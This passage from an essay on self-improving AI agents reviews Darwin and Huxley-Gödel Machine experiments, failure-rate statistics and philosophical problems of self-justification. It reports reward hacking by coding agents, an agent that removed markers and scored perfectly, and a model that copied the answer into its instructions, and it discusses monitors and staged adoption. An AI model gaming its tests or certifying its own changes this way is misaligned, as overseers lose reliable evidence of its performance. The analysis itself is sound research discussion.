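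The researchers then tested for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the purpose of the task. On a type of programming task that was not used in the selection, the rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. So selection by test scores does not always increase reward hacking, though 32% is still high. The result comes from a company testing its own system, and the experiment does not show that hiding the scores caused the fall. A better experiment would repeat the run several times with hidden scores and several times with visible ones.

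### New tasks and changed circumstances

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on one benchmark also did better on another. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the initial agent scored 20.0% and the SWE-bench agent scored 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues see both results as evidence of general skill, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent developed there.

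The gains also depended on the language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the initial agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

Results from other systems are mixed too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a test in two phases, with new tasks in the second. GEPA, a program that revises a language model's instructions after examining the model's failures, made strong gains in the first phase, but its revisions helped only weakly on the new tasks or made performance worse. Srikanth and colleagues had more success with AIDE². On four benchmarks not used in the selection, its final agent beat the initial one and did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks, but it was a single task that each agent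 attempted three times. On two of the benchmarks, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one.

The choice of practice tasks seems to matter. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) reports on agents that rewrite their own code to get better at proving theorems. One run used a fixed set of practice problems, and the other made the problems harder as the agents improved. The initial agent solved 12.7% of a separate set of test problems. The best agent from the fixed run solved 32.0%, and the best from the run with harder problems solved 45.1%. The comparison slightly favours the second run, because the researchers chose the best of nine agents from it and the best of only two from the first, but this probably doesn't explain a 13-point gap.

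*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) measures such effects more cleanly. Its game-based software creates the final test tasks first, then rejects new practice tasks that duplicate them. The agent revises itself using only the practice tasks. The final tasks form five levels of generalisation, so the results can also show how far an improvement extends.

Even a well-designed test cannot fully represent the conditions of later use if using the candidate changes them. Suppose the incumbent is right on 80% of both easy and hard questions, while the candidate is right on 97.5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If a fifth of the test questions are hard, the candidate scores 90%. But people may respond to its success by bringing harder questions. Once half the questions are hard, the candidate is right less than 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the incumbent.

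A randomised trial would give direct evidence about such shifts in the mixture of questions. The agent could randomly assign some groups of users to the candidate and others to the incumbent, then follow them for several months. It would have to assign whole groups, because if it assigned single questions, both procedures would face the same changed mixture. If the candidate kept the advantage that the test predicted, this would be good evidence that results from such tests carry over.

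### A good score and good descendants

A self-improving agent writes its successors as well as performing tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that better coders are also better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it holds only weakly.

Their measure uses the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. The researchers estimate it as

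tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade.

Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its two descendants pass 25 and 20. Agent B passes 24, and its two descendants pass 30 and 33. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 75 of 180 tests, or 42%, and B's has passed 87 of 180, or 48%. A search guided by each agent's own score would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, although its choice is partly random.

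The researchers tested how well each measure correlated with the best score that later appeared among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.778 for theirs, and on Polyglot it was 0.383 and 0.626. They left out the branch that contained the best descendant so that their estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations are weighted toward estimates based on more tests. Without the weights, the SWE-bench correlations are much closer, at 0.406 and 0.512.

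The new measure also uses more information, because it includes the results of an agent's descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its CMP estimate is just its own score. The measure therefore helps an agent choose which earlier version to build on, but not decide whether to trust a candidate it has just written.

With the same number of tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that scored 56.7% on the 60 tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. That difference of two tasks is weak evidence of a better result, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, it improved its initial agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that it had not used, the improved agent led the initial one by about 5 points instead of 8.

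Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that the true CMP values could be used to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices in a simplified setting. In that setting, only the final agent's performance counts, proofs take no time, and each change uses one unit of a fixed budget. The result of a task also cannot depend on what happened before it, whereas in real use one bad answer may make the next question harder.

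### Whether the agent knows what to fix

An agent whose best score has risen for 80 rounds might conclude that it has become good at diagnosing its own faults and can adopt its next rewrite with less testing. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, examined whether this conclusion would be justified for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The machine usually chooses one of the parent's failed tasks at random, and a language model studies that failure before suggesting a change. If the failure guides the change, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Among 145 changes in the public logs, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), and it solved the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, and there was no sign that studying a failure helped to fix it. This comparison had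 about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

On SWE-bench, a typical change fixed about seven and broke about six of the roughly 58 tasks that both parent and child had attempted. To test whether selection could explain the rising scores, He simulated changes that helped and harmed equally on average. The best score in the simulations was typically 51%, close to the real machine's 50%. For a version of the machine that always built on its latest working agent, whatever its score, the simulation gave 24% and the real machine reached 23%.

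The machine's gains can still be real despite these results, because the simulated changes had real effects and selection kept the good ones. But the results suggest that the gains may depend on the tests. An agent that skipped the tests because of its good record would be adopting changes that help little on average. However, He's method cannot detect a change that helps with all failures equally. The language model also had instructions to suggest general improvements, and the agent that carried out its suggestions never saw the failed task.

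He also ran controlled experiments with two small language models, of about four billion parameters each, that revised their own written instructions. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B received a question it had got wrong and the correct answer, then revised its instructions. It got that question right after 14 of 27 revisions, when about 7.6 would be expected if the feedback had no specific effect. But its score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, often because it had also rewritten a line about the length and format of its answers. In one revision, it copied the correct answer into the instructions.

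The second experiment protected the answer format and tested the revised instructions on questions that had not been used to revise them. When Qwen saw its own failure on a question, it fixed that question 20 percentage points more often than when it saw a similar failure. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was about 7 points and could have been due to chance. When the instructions contained a deliberately planted false rule, which told Qwen to round results to the nearest ten, eight rounds of revision raised its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 15 points. When the instructions were already sound, accuracy hardly changed.

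The results from small models may not hold for larger ones, and the logs cover only one self-modifying system. Other developers could run the same check with little effort by choosing at random which failure to show the agent and recording what each change fixes and breaks. If larger systems fixed the chosen failure more often and also improved on new tasks, their records would be better evidence of whether their next changes will work.

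### Failures too rare to appear

A candidate that has never failed may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agent needs enough faultless trials that a candidate with that rate would get through them at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

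To show with 95% confidence that its procedure's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. In general, a limit of p on the failure rate requires about 3/p such trials, so 100 trials support a limit of only about 3%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. If one failure occurs, the agent needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

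Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses is 63%. The trials used to estimate the rate also have to be independent and resemble later use. If an agent asks 300 different questions in ten nearly identical versions each, its evidence is closer to 300 trials than to 3,000. Even if every answer is correct, that supports an upper limit of only about 1% on the failure rate. A program that fails only after a certain date could pass any number of trials before then.

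Adding a monitor that catches failures before they do harm could reduce the number of trials needed, provided that it catches real failures as reliably as ones the designers plant. With 368 faultless trials, the agent can be 97.5% confident that the candidate fails less than 1% of the time. If the monitor also catches all of 36 planted failures, the agent can be 97.5% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of such failures. Together, these results support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for uncaught failures, with 95% confidence and only 404 trials. Whether the monitor catches real failures as reliably as planted ones is least certain for failures that nobody has thought of.

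The agent could also adopt the candidate in stages. Suppose it must answer 100,000 questions, and the candidate has a serious failure once in every 1,000. If the agent uses the candidate for all of them, it should expect about 100 failures. If it uses the candidate for only the first 3,000, it has a 95% chance of seeing a failure by then, and it can return to the incumbent as soon as it does. The first stage also tests the candidate on real questions, though it may not reveal problems that arise only when the candidate answers most of them.

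An agent can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that works. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive and a record of every change. An agent must also recognise that the new version has failed. For example, the agent that removed the markers had a perfect score, so nothing in its score showed that the change should be reversed. Returning to an earlier version also does not help if the first failure does damage that the agent cannot repair.

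## Whether the agent's own standard can be justified

Every test of a candidate relies on things it does not examine. To score the candidate in the running example, the agent compared 100 answers with an answer key, counted the matches and put the total into a formula. It therefore relied on the key, its own counting, the proof behind the formula, and the general practice of expecting a procedure to keep performing as it has so far. These make up the agent's standard. If the standard is faulty, the agent may adopt bad candidates and reject good ones without noticing, because it would use the same standard to look for the fault.

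The agent could test the standard too, but that test would need its own standard. Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone worried about self-improving machines, usually by asking what entitles a person to rely on logic, perception or memory.

### Carroll's regress

The logician and children's author Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), gave the best-known version of the problem. A tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid's geometry, and Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion:

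- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C, then asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise still has not accepted Z.

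The usual lesson is that a reasoner believes its premises but follows its rules of inference. In a program, a premise is a sentence in memory, and a rule is code that acts on such sentences. Suppose the agent's memory contains "The candidate passed the test" and "If a candidate passes the test, adopt it". The agent won't adopt the candidate unless some part of the program draws the conclusion from sentences of this form, and storing a third sentence about the first two doesn't help. The agent must therefore start with at least one rule that it follows without first accepting an argument for it.

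Carroll's story does not show which rule the designers should build in. They could choose modus ponens, the rule of inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", or just as easily the fallacy of inferring *p* from *q* and "if *p*, then *q*". An agent that followed the fallacy would conclude that a candidate must be reliable because reliable candidates pass the test and this one passed.

### Supporting a source with its own outputs

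An agent might try to support its standard by citing the standard's record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined this kind of argument, mainly for sense perception. Someone checks a large number of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but checking the beliefs requires perception. Even with cameras and other instruments, somebody has to read the last instrument in the chain. Arguing from the successful predictions that perception allows has the same weakness, because people have to observe that the predictions came true.

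Alston calls this epistemic circularity. A person who uses the argument already relies on its conclusion in practice, even if they have never stated it. He calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability relies on the source itself, and he finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic.

Alston thinks that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that people may believe what they seem to see unless they have a reason not to, even if they have no opinion about whether perception is reliable. Then the beliefs on the list are justified, and the 97% is real evidence. Alston defends this supposition with a regress argument. If a justified belief about a tree required both seeing the tree and a justified belief that seeing is reliable, the two together would form a larger basis for the belief about the tree.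 By the same reasoning, one would also need a justified belief that this larger basis is reliable, and so on. Since the demand has to stop somewhere, Alston sees no reason to make it at all.

He concedes two limits. The argument cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts perception even in practice, because that person will not accept the premises. It can only lead someone who already relies on perception to believe explicitly that it is reliable. There is also no way to show that *everything* one used in the argument was justified. Anyone who tries soon has to use the conclusion as a premise, which is circular in the ordinary sense. (This second limit depends on his disputed view that a way of forming beliefs can justify them only if it is reliable.)

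An agent can therefore use its sensors and arithmetic to collect evidence that they work. If it refused to act until it had shown every part of its standard to be sound, it would never act.

### A candidate that marks its own answers

If such arguments can justify anything, they seem to make justification too easy. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case of bootstrapping in which a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, without any evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and, since she can also see the reading, that the gauge is right this time. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank.

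Stewart Cohen argues that the problem affects every theory that allows a source to justify beliefs before one has any justification for thinking the source reliable. Alston's theory is one of these. Some philosophers avoid the problem by arguing that people are entitled to consider perception reliable before they have any experience of it. But an agent has no such entitlement to consider a procedure reliable when it has just written that procedure itself.

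Suppose the agent has no answer key and asks the candidate to mark its own 100 answers. The candidate works out each answer again, gets the same result because it is deterministic, and marks it right. It scores 100 out of 100. Hoeffding's formula gives a lower bound of about 0.88, and the candidate passes. But a candidate that is always wrong would also score 100, as would one that answers yes to everything.

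The agent can see what went wrong by comparing probabilities. The score of 100 was certain whether the candidate's true rate is 90% or 50%, so it should leave the agent's prior unchanged. A check supports a procedure only if a bad procedure would have been less likely to pass it. To apply this principle, however, the agent has to treat the candidate's outputs as claims that may be false. An agent designed to store a trusted procedure's outputs directly as facts would record 100 successes, as Roxanne did.

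Marking its own answers can provide some evidence if the candidate's second attempt can differ from its first. Suppose the candidate uses random numbers, and its mistakes on the two attempts are independent. If it is right with probability *p*, its two answers to a yes-or-no question agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement is 82% for a candidate that is right 90% of the time, 68% for one that is right 80% of the time, and 50% for one that guesses. But it is also 82% for a candidate that is right only 10% of the time. Agreement measures how consistent the candidate is, so it can't reveal a mistake the candidate makes every time.

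Using the incumbent to mark the answers creates the opposite bias. Suppose the incumbent is right 80% of the time. If the two procedures make independent mistakes, a perfect candidate will match the incumbent on 80% of questions, and a candidate that is right 90% of the time will match it on 74%. An exact copy of the incumbent will match it on every question. An agent that counted matches as right answers would therefore prefer the copy to the perfect candidate. It could correct for this, because a candidate with accuracy p has a match rate of 0.2 + 0.6p, but only if it already knew how accurate the incumbent is and that the mistakes are independent.

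*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises a natural objection: if a method is legitimate, why shouldn't it be used to certify itself? With a deterministic candidate like this one, an illegitimate method would also pass, and the agent runs the check because it doesn't know whether its method is legitimate.

### Rules that need no prior justification

One reply to the regress is that people may use certain rules without first having a reason to think them reliable. Paul Boghossian defends this for basic logic by arguing that someone who was never disposed to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" would not mean *if* by that word. People therefore cannot first understand "if" and then decide whether to reason with modus ponens. On this view, they may even use modus ponens to argue that modus ponens is valid, which makes the argument rule-circular.

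In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a word that shows this cannot be the whole answer. The word, "tonk", has two rules: from *p*, infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*", infer *q*. Anyone who follows both can infer anything from anything. Rules that give a word its meaning can therefore be bad, so Boghossian has to exclude defective words. His reply also seems less useful for learning from experience, because two people can draw different conclusions from a score of 90 out of 100 and still mean the same by every word they use.

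Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, look for a reply that covers logic, perception and inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whatever best explains the evidence. They argue that some projects are not optional for a rational thinker, such as explaining the world, planning for the future and deciding what to do. A thinker may use a method as basic, without prior evidence for it, if such a project meets two conditions:

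1. The thinker can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. The thinker cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

The idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who imagined a blind man lost in the mountains. The man feels a path with his stick. He has no evidence that it leads to safety, but it is his only chance, so he would be foolish not to follow it.

Reichenbach defended induction in this way, and critics replied that his argument supports infinitely many rival rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter accept that this kind of argument also supports close rivals, such as a slightly different way of ranking explanations. They deny that it supports wild ones, such as always choosing the third-worst explanation, because nobody could succeed by using them. A method that could succeed but was still clearly unreasonable would be a counterexample to their view.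 They conjecture that there isn't one, but their main evidence is that they cannot think of any.

They also accept an uncomfortable consequence. Someone who reasons exactly as we do but whom a demon constantly deceives may not be entitled to the same methods, even though that person has done nothing irresponsible, because the methods may be unable to succeed there. In the later *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, Schechter argues against three motivations for holding that a thinker's entitlement depends only on what is available from the inside.

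For an agent with a new procedure, the most important point is that this reply covers only basic methods, the ones that don't rest on a thinker's other methods. Enoch and Schechter imagine someone threatening to make it impossible for you to understand the world unless you adopt a silly method. You might have a practical reason to adopt it, but it would not be basic for you, because you would be adopting it on the basis of reasoning about the threat. A procedure that an agent adopts after testing it is not basic either, so it needs the support of the methods the agent already uses.

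This also distinguishes two kinds of rule-circular argument. People may argue that inference to the best explanation must be reliable because science has been so successful, even though that argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. But they may not use astrology to show that astrology works, because they would first need a reason to trust astrology. Likewise, when a candidate procedure marks its own answers, the agent needs a reason to trust the procedure before relying on those marks.

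The boundary is less clear after a complete replacement, when the candidate may have become basic for the successor. On Enoch and Schechter's account, the successor's entitlement would then seem to depend on the two conditions, not on how carefully its predecessor chose. Besides, the first condition requires only that success be possible. An agent's designers also want to know how likely success is, and learning that nothing else would have worked either doesn't help them.

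### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave up the search for a starting point for justification in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that people justify rules of inference by their fit with the particular inferences they accept, and justify those inferences by their fit with the rules. People change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later called the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium.

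An agent can improve its standard without first proving any part of it. The agent in the running example might begin with the rule that candidates with higher scores deserve more trust. By that rule, the agent should trust the candidate that marked its own answers and scored 100. The agent finds this unacceptable, so it changes the rule to count only checks that a bad candidate would probably fail. The new rule also reduces its confidence in some earlier favourites that had passed easy tests.

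But a reasoner can also bring bad rules and bad judgements into agreement. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads, and that some might still accept this as a rule after reflection. These people's rules and judgements would agree, but they would still lose money on bets. Goodman's method therefore needs some way to correct rules and judgements that fit each other but not what actually happens.

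Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), on the website Read the Sequences, describes reasoners who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If someone asks why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they reply that it has never worked before, so it is bound to work now. Their rule supports itself as well as ordinary induction does.

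Such reasoners can still obey the laws of probability. Suppose one of them believes the candidate started with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and draws from them at random without replacement. After 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, only 10 of the remaining 100 are right, so the next answer has a 10% chance of being right. With the uniform prior used earlier, the same score gives a chance of about 89%. Both calculations are correct, and no rule for updating on evidence determines which prior to use.

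Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade such a reasoner. He points out that no argument can persuade a rock, and that a listener with no built-in modus ponens might be impossible to persuade too. He advises examining every principle one has, including those used in the examination, with the best reasoning one currently has, since there is nothing else to use. Even someone who let a computer program decide the question would be relying on their own decision to trust the program.

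Yudkowsky distinguishes this from declaring an assumption to be beyond question. His example of bad circularity is a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom weighs 20 grams". Someone who asks how those sentences got on the paper finds nothing that connects them with real helium atoms. By contrast, someone who asks how people came to learn from experience finds that natural selection would have eliminated brains that did the opposite. This explanation itself relies on learning from experience, as he admits, but evidence that human brains developed in a quite different way would weaken it.

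This is good advice for a reasoner that is already mostly sound, but it gives no guarantee to one that is not. Yudkowsky grants that most randomly generated minds would probably end up wrong if left to reach agreement with themselves. He also leaves it to common sense to distinguish acceptable circular reasoning from the vicious kind. An artificial agent would need a similar explanation of how its design and training gave it reliable methods, and people could check much of it themselves.

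### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asks what it means for a method to support itself. An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. Since it can estimate any quantity, it can estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. Lewis says that a method recommends another if it estimates that no rival is more accurate, and that a method is immodest if it recommends itself. (The experts discussed earlier are modest in a different sense, because they are unsure what the expert opinions are.) He compares inductive methods to consumer magazines that all publish rankings of consumer magazines. To choose a magazine by its ranking, a reader would already have to know which one to trust.

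A method is not trustworthy just because it recommends itself. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who checked whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she saw the answer "Yes". But he argues that a trustworthy method must be immodest, meaning that it estimates no rival to be more accurate than itself. Suppose a person trusts a method that estimates some rival to be more accurate. If they trust it, they should switch to the rival. If the rival recommends a third method, they should switch again, so their trust can be stable only if the method is immodest.

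To see whether immodesty could also help with choosing a method, Lewis applied it to a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. For a candidate that has been right r times out of n, these methods set the probability that the next answer will be right at

(r + λ/2) / (n + λ).

The number λ determines how cautious the method is. With λ = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession. For 90 right answers out of 100, the method gives 0.90 with λ = 0, about 0.89 with λ = 2, and 0.70 with λ = 100.

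Lewis proved that under one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, which averages squared errors, exactly one λ is immodest for any given sample. But if every case in the sample is alike, or if the sample is empty, that λ is 0. After a single right answer, the method with λ = 0 is certain that the next answer will be right. Lewis blamed this result on the measure of accuracy or the narrow choice of methods, and kept immodesty as a requirement.

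Changing the measure produces the opposite problem. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) discusses Stephen Spielman's proposal to ignore a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. Every λ is then immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty excludes none of them.

Two people who disagree about the chance that an answer is right can each expect their own forecast to score better. Suppose a forecast of *x* receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the answer is right and x² if it is wrong. Someone who believes the chance is 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.09 for announcing 0.9 and 0.10 for announcing 0.8. Someone who believes it is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for announcing 0.8 and 0.17 for announcing 0.9.

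An immodest agent can still adopt a new procedure. In the calculation, both people know both forecasts in advance, but an agent usually doesn't know what a candidate procedure will answer. It can therefore expect the candidate's answers to be more accurate than its own, just as a patient who hasn't yet heard a doctor's diagnosis can expect it to be better than their own guess.

Lewis goes too far when he writes that any immodest method deserves more trust than any modest one. A weather service that admits a rival is slightly better is still far more trustworthy than the crystal ball. Elsewhere he restricts the comparison to methods that are otherwise adequate. This excludes the crystal ball, but the agent then needs some other ground for deciding which methods are adequate.

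### Whether good predictions can correct a built-in standard

These problems become more serious if an agent designs its own successors. In his Arbital essay, Christiano describes the fear that designers will leave out some valid pattern of reasoning. The first agent would then regard that pattern as an error and build successors that also reject it, so the omission may become permanent. Such a system might reason well about most things but be unable to reason about its own behaviour.

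Christiano doubts that this would happen. He expects an agent that is good at prediction to accept, at least provisionally, whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions. It could learn the laws of arithmetic this way, just as it learns the laws of nature. He points out that people have argued about the rules of logic and mathematics throughout history and developed them to fit the facts. If human brains contain built-in rules of logic, natural selection put them there without using logic. He also thinks people trust themselves because they have observed that they are often right, not because of an axiom.

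Suppose the designers leave out proof by mathematical induction, which establishes a claim for every number by showing that it is true of the first number and that whenever it is true of one number it is true of the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that this is a form of deduction, despite its name. The agent can check that the first 10 odd numbers add up to 10², and the first 1,000 to 1,000², but suppose it cannot prove that the first *n* add up to *n*² for every *n*. If it also runs a procedure that uses mathematical induction, it will find that the procedure's claims are true whenever it checks them. It can then rely on further claims before checking them. A logical inductor comes to trust the short-run consistency of a stronger formal system in much the same way.

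But the agent has to be able to use such evidence. If it acts only on proofs and its axioms don't include X, a thousand successes for X won't allow it to use X in a proof. The fear is therefore much better founded for a proof-based agent than for the kind of predictor Christiano has in mind. But even a predictor will have no track record for X if it considers X an error and never runs a procedure that uses it.

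Christiano also assumes that the agent already favours what has worked. Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify this practice without assuming that the future will resemble the past. *In Search for Optimal Methods* explains that Reichenbach's argument failed because some other method, such as clairvoyance, might predict better than ordinary induction. Schurz's answer is meta-induction, which bases its predictions on the track records of all the methods the agent can access. If a clairvoyant does best, meta-induction can follow them.

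The simplest way to choose between methods by their track records, imitating whichever has done best so far, can fail badly. Suppose the agent switches between two methods only when the other takes the lead, and each method starts to fail when the agent follows it and recovers when the agent leaves it. The agent could then be wrong every time, while each method is right about half the time.

The weighted mixture described earlier does better because its guarantee holds for any sequence of answers. This gives the agent a reason to learn from success that does not depend on past success. But the proof of this guarantee uses logic and arithmetic, so it cannot justify either without circularity.

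Some standards differ in ways that the record does not show. Suppose one procedure always agrees with the incumbent, while another agrees with it until the end of next year and then gives the opposite answers. Their records today are identical, so only a prior preference, such as one for simpler rules, can favour the first. Goodman made the same point with the word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue. Once the date in a particular false rule has passed, the record will show that the rule is false, but infinitely many similar rules with later dates will remain untested.

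Predictive success also provides little justification where nobody can check the conclusion, a limit that logical inductors also face with unsettled claims. For example, it cannot justify axioms about very large infinite sets unless those axioms lead to simpler claims that the agent can check.

Standards for deciding what to do are the hardest to reach in this way. Enoch and Schechter include deliberation among the projects a rational thinker cannot give up, and argue that people have to rely on their intuitions about what they ought to do. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the earlier candidate with an expected gain of 42 and a 1% chance of losing 5,000. The first adopts it, and the second refuses because it will not risk a loss of more than 1,000 for so small a gain. No outcome can show that either predicted better. Over many such choices the first agent will probably gain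 more, but the second may deny that the average is what matters. An agent whose designers left out the right attitude to risk could become an excellent forecaster without ever acquiring that attitude.

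## Whether to replace the core or keep it fixed

An agent uses its core to decide which procedures to use next. Most new procedures, such as a better weather model, leave its standard of judgement unchanged. But if the agent rewrites its core, it will judge every later candidate by the new core's standard, including any proposal to restore the old core. The agent can avoid this by keeping its core fixed and running new procedures under it, or it can rewrite the core like any other part of itself, as a Gödel machine may.

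### Running new procedures under a fixed core

An agent with a general core can use a new procedure without overwriting anything, just as a computer can run a new program without new hardware. It stores the new procedure next to the old one and lets the core choose between them for each question. If the new procedure is always better, the core will always choose it, and the old one only takes up memory. The old one is still there if the new one turns out to be faulty.

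It is doubtful whether this counts as self-modification. An agent that writes and runs a separate algorithm has made a tool without changing the algorithm that decided to make it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues draw a similar line in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, respond differently to the same situation as they learn. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification, because a single unchanging rule determines how the agent responds to its whole history. A logical inductor is fixed in the same sense, however much its prices change.

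The choice between replacing the core and keeping it fixed matters less if the core leaves every decision to the candidate. An agent whose core always follows the candidate without checking it behaves just as it would if the candidate had replaced the core. Keeping the core fixed adds only the ability to take a decision back from the candidate.

A fixed core can even run a better core as one of its programs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, compares two methods of searching for a program that solves a problem. The cruder method, SIMPLE, works from a numbered list of all programs. The first program gets half the steps, the second gets a quarter, and so on, so program number k gets one step in 2ᵏ. SEARCH divides its time more cleverly, but it is also a program, so it has a number on SIMPLE's list. If that number were 20, SIMPLE would give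 SEARCH about one step in a million. Apart from a short delay at the start, SIMPLE would then be at most about a million times slower than SEARCH. Hutter would still use SEARCH in practice, because such factors matter.

### Hutter's algorithm

Both methods are versions of Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and checks each result as it appears, so it suits problems like factoring, where checking is quick. A program of l bits gets 2⁻ˡ of the time. If the shortest good program has 100 bits, the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long as running and checking that program alone.

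Hutter's own algorithm avoids this factor by searching through proofs. It works for well-defined problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* explains this term as covering problems whose solutions one can formally prove correct, with a provable time limit that is quick to calculate. The algorithm starts with an input x and a program or exact specification, p\*, that defines the right answers. It then runs three processes in parallel:

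1. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system, from the shortest upwards. When a proof shows that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input, and never takes longer than a time bound t, process A adds p and t to a list.
2. Process B gets another 10%. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the input x, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
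3. Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest time bound so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program is now the best. As soon as a program finishes, process C outputs its answer and stops everything.

Hutter proves that for every program p that process A can find, the total time is at most

5·t(x) + d·time_t(x) + c.

Here t(x) is p's time bound for the input x, and time_t(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x.

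The 5 comes from process C's schedule. Suppose the best program needs at most t steps. Process C succeeds no later than its first attempt of more than t steps, which has at most 2t steps. Its attempts up to then take less than 4t steps in total, and since process C gets only 80% of the time, the overall total is less than 5t.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps. A cleverer method takes a constant times n^2.81 steps, but the constant is so large that the usual method is faster for tables of practical size. Hutter did not know whether some method needs only a constant times n² log n steps. If such a method and the necessary proofs exist, his algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on very large tables, even though nobody has discovered the method.

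A wrong program can get onto the list only if the formal system proves something false. But the system cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm always gives the right answer, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this kind. Process A would therefore never put Hutter's algorithm on the list. This is related to the Löbian obstacle, but it does no harm here, because the designers approve the fixed core once, from outside the system, and it never has to approve itself.

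### The constants

Process A tries every possible proof, so the constant c more than doubles with each extra bit in the shortest proof about p. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

Schmidhuber considers this the main reason to let a machine rewrite everything. He puts the slowdown in such designs at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A fixed proof searcher can never reduce it, but a Gödel machine can switch to a faster searcher if it proves that the switch is worthwhile. He also objects that Hutter's algorithm proves more than it needs to, because it accepts only programs that are correct for every input, even when the agent faces only one.

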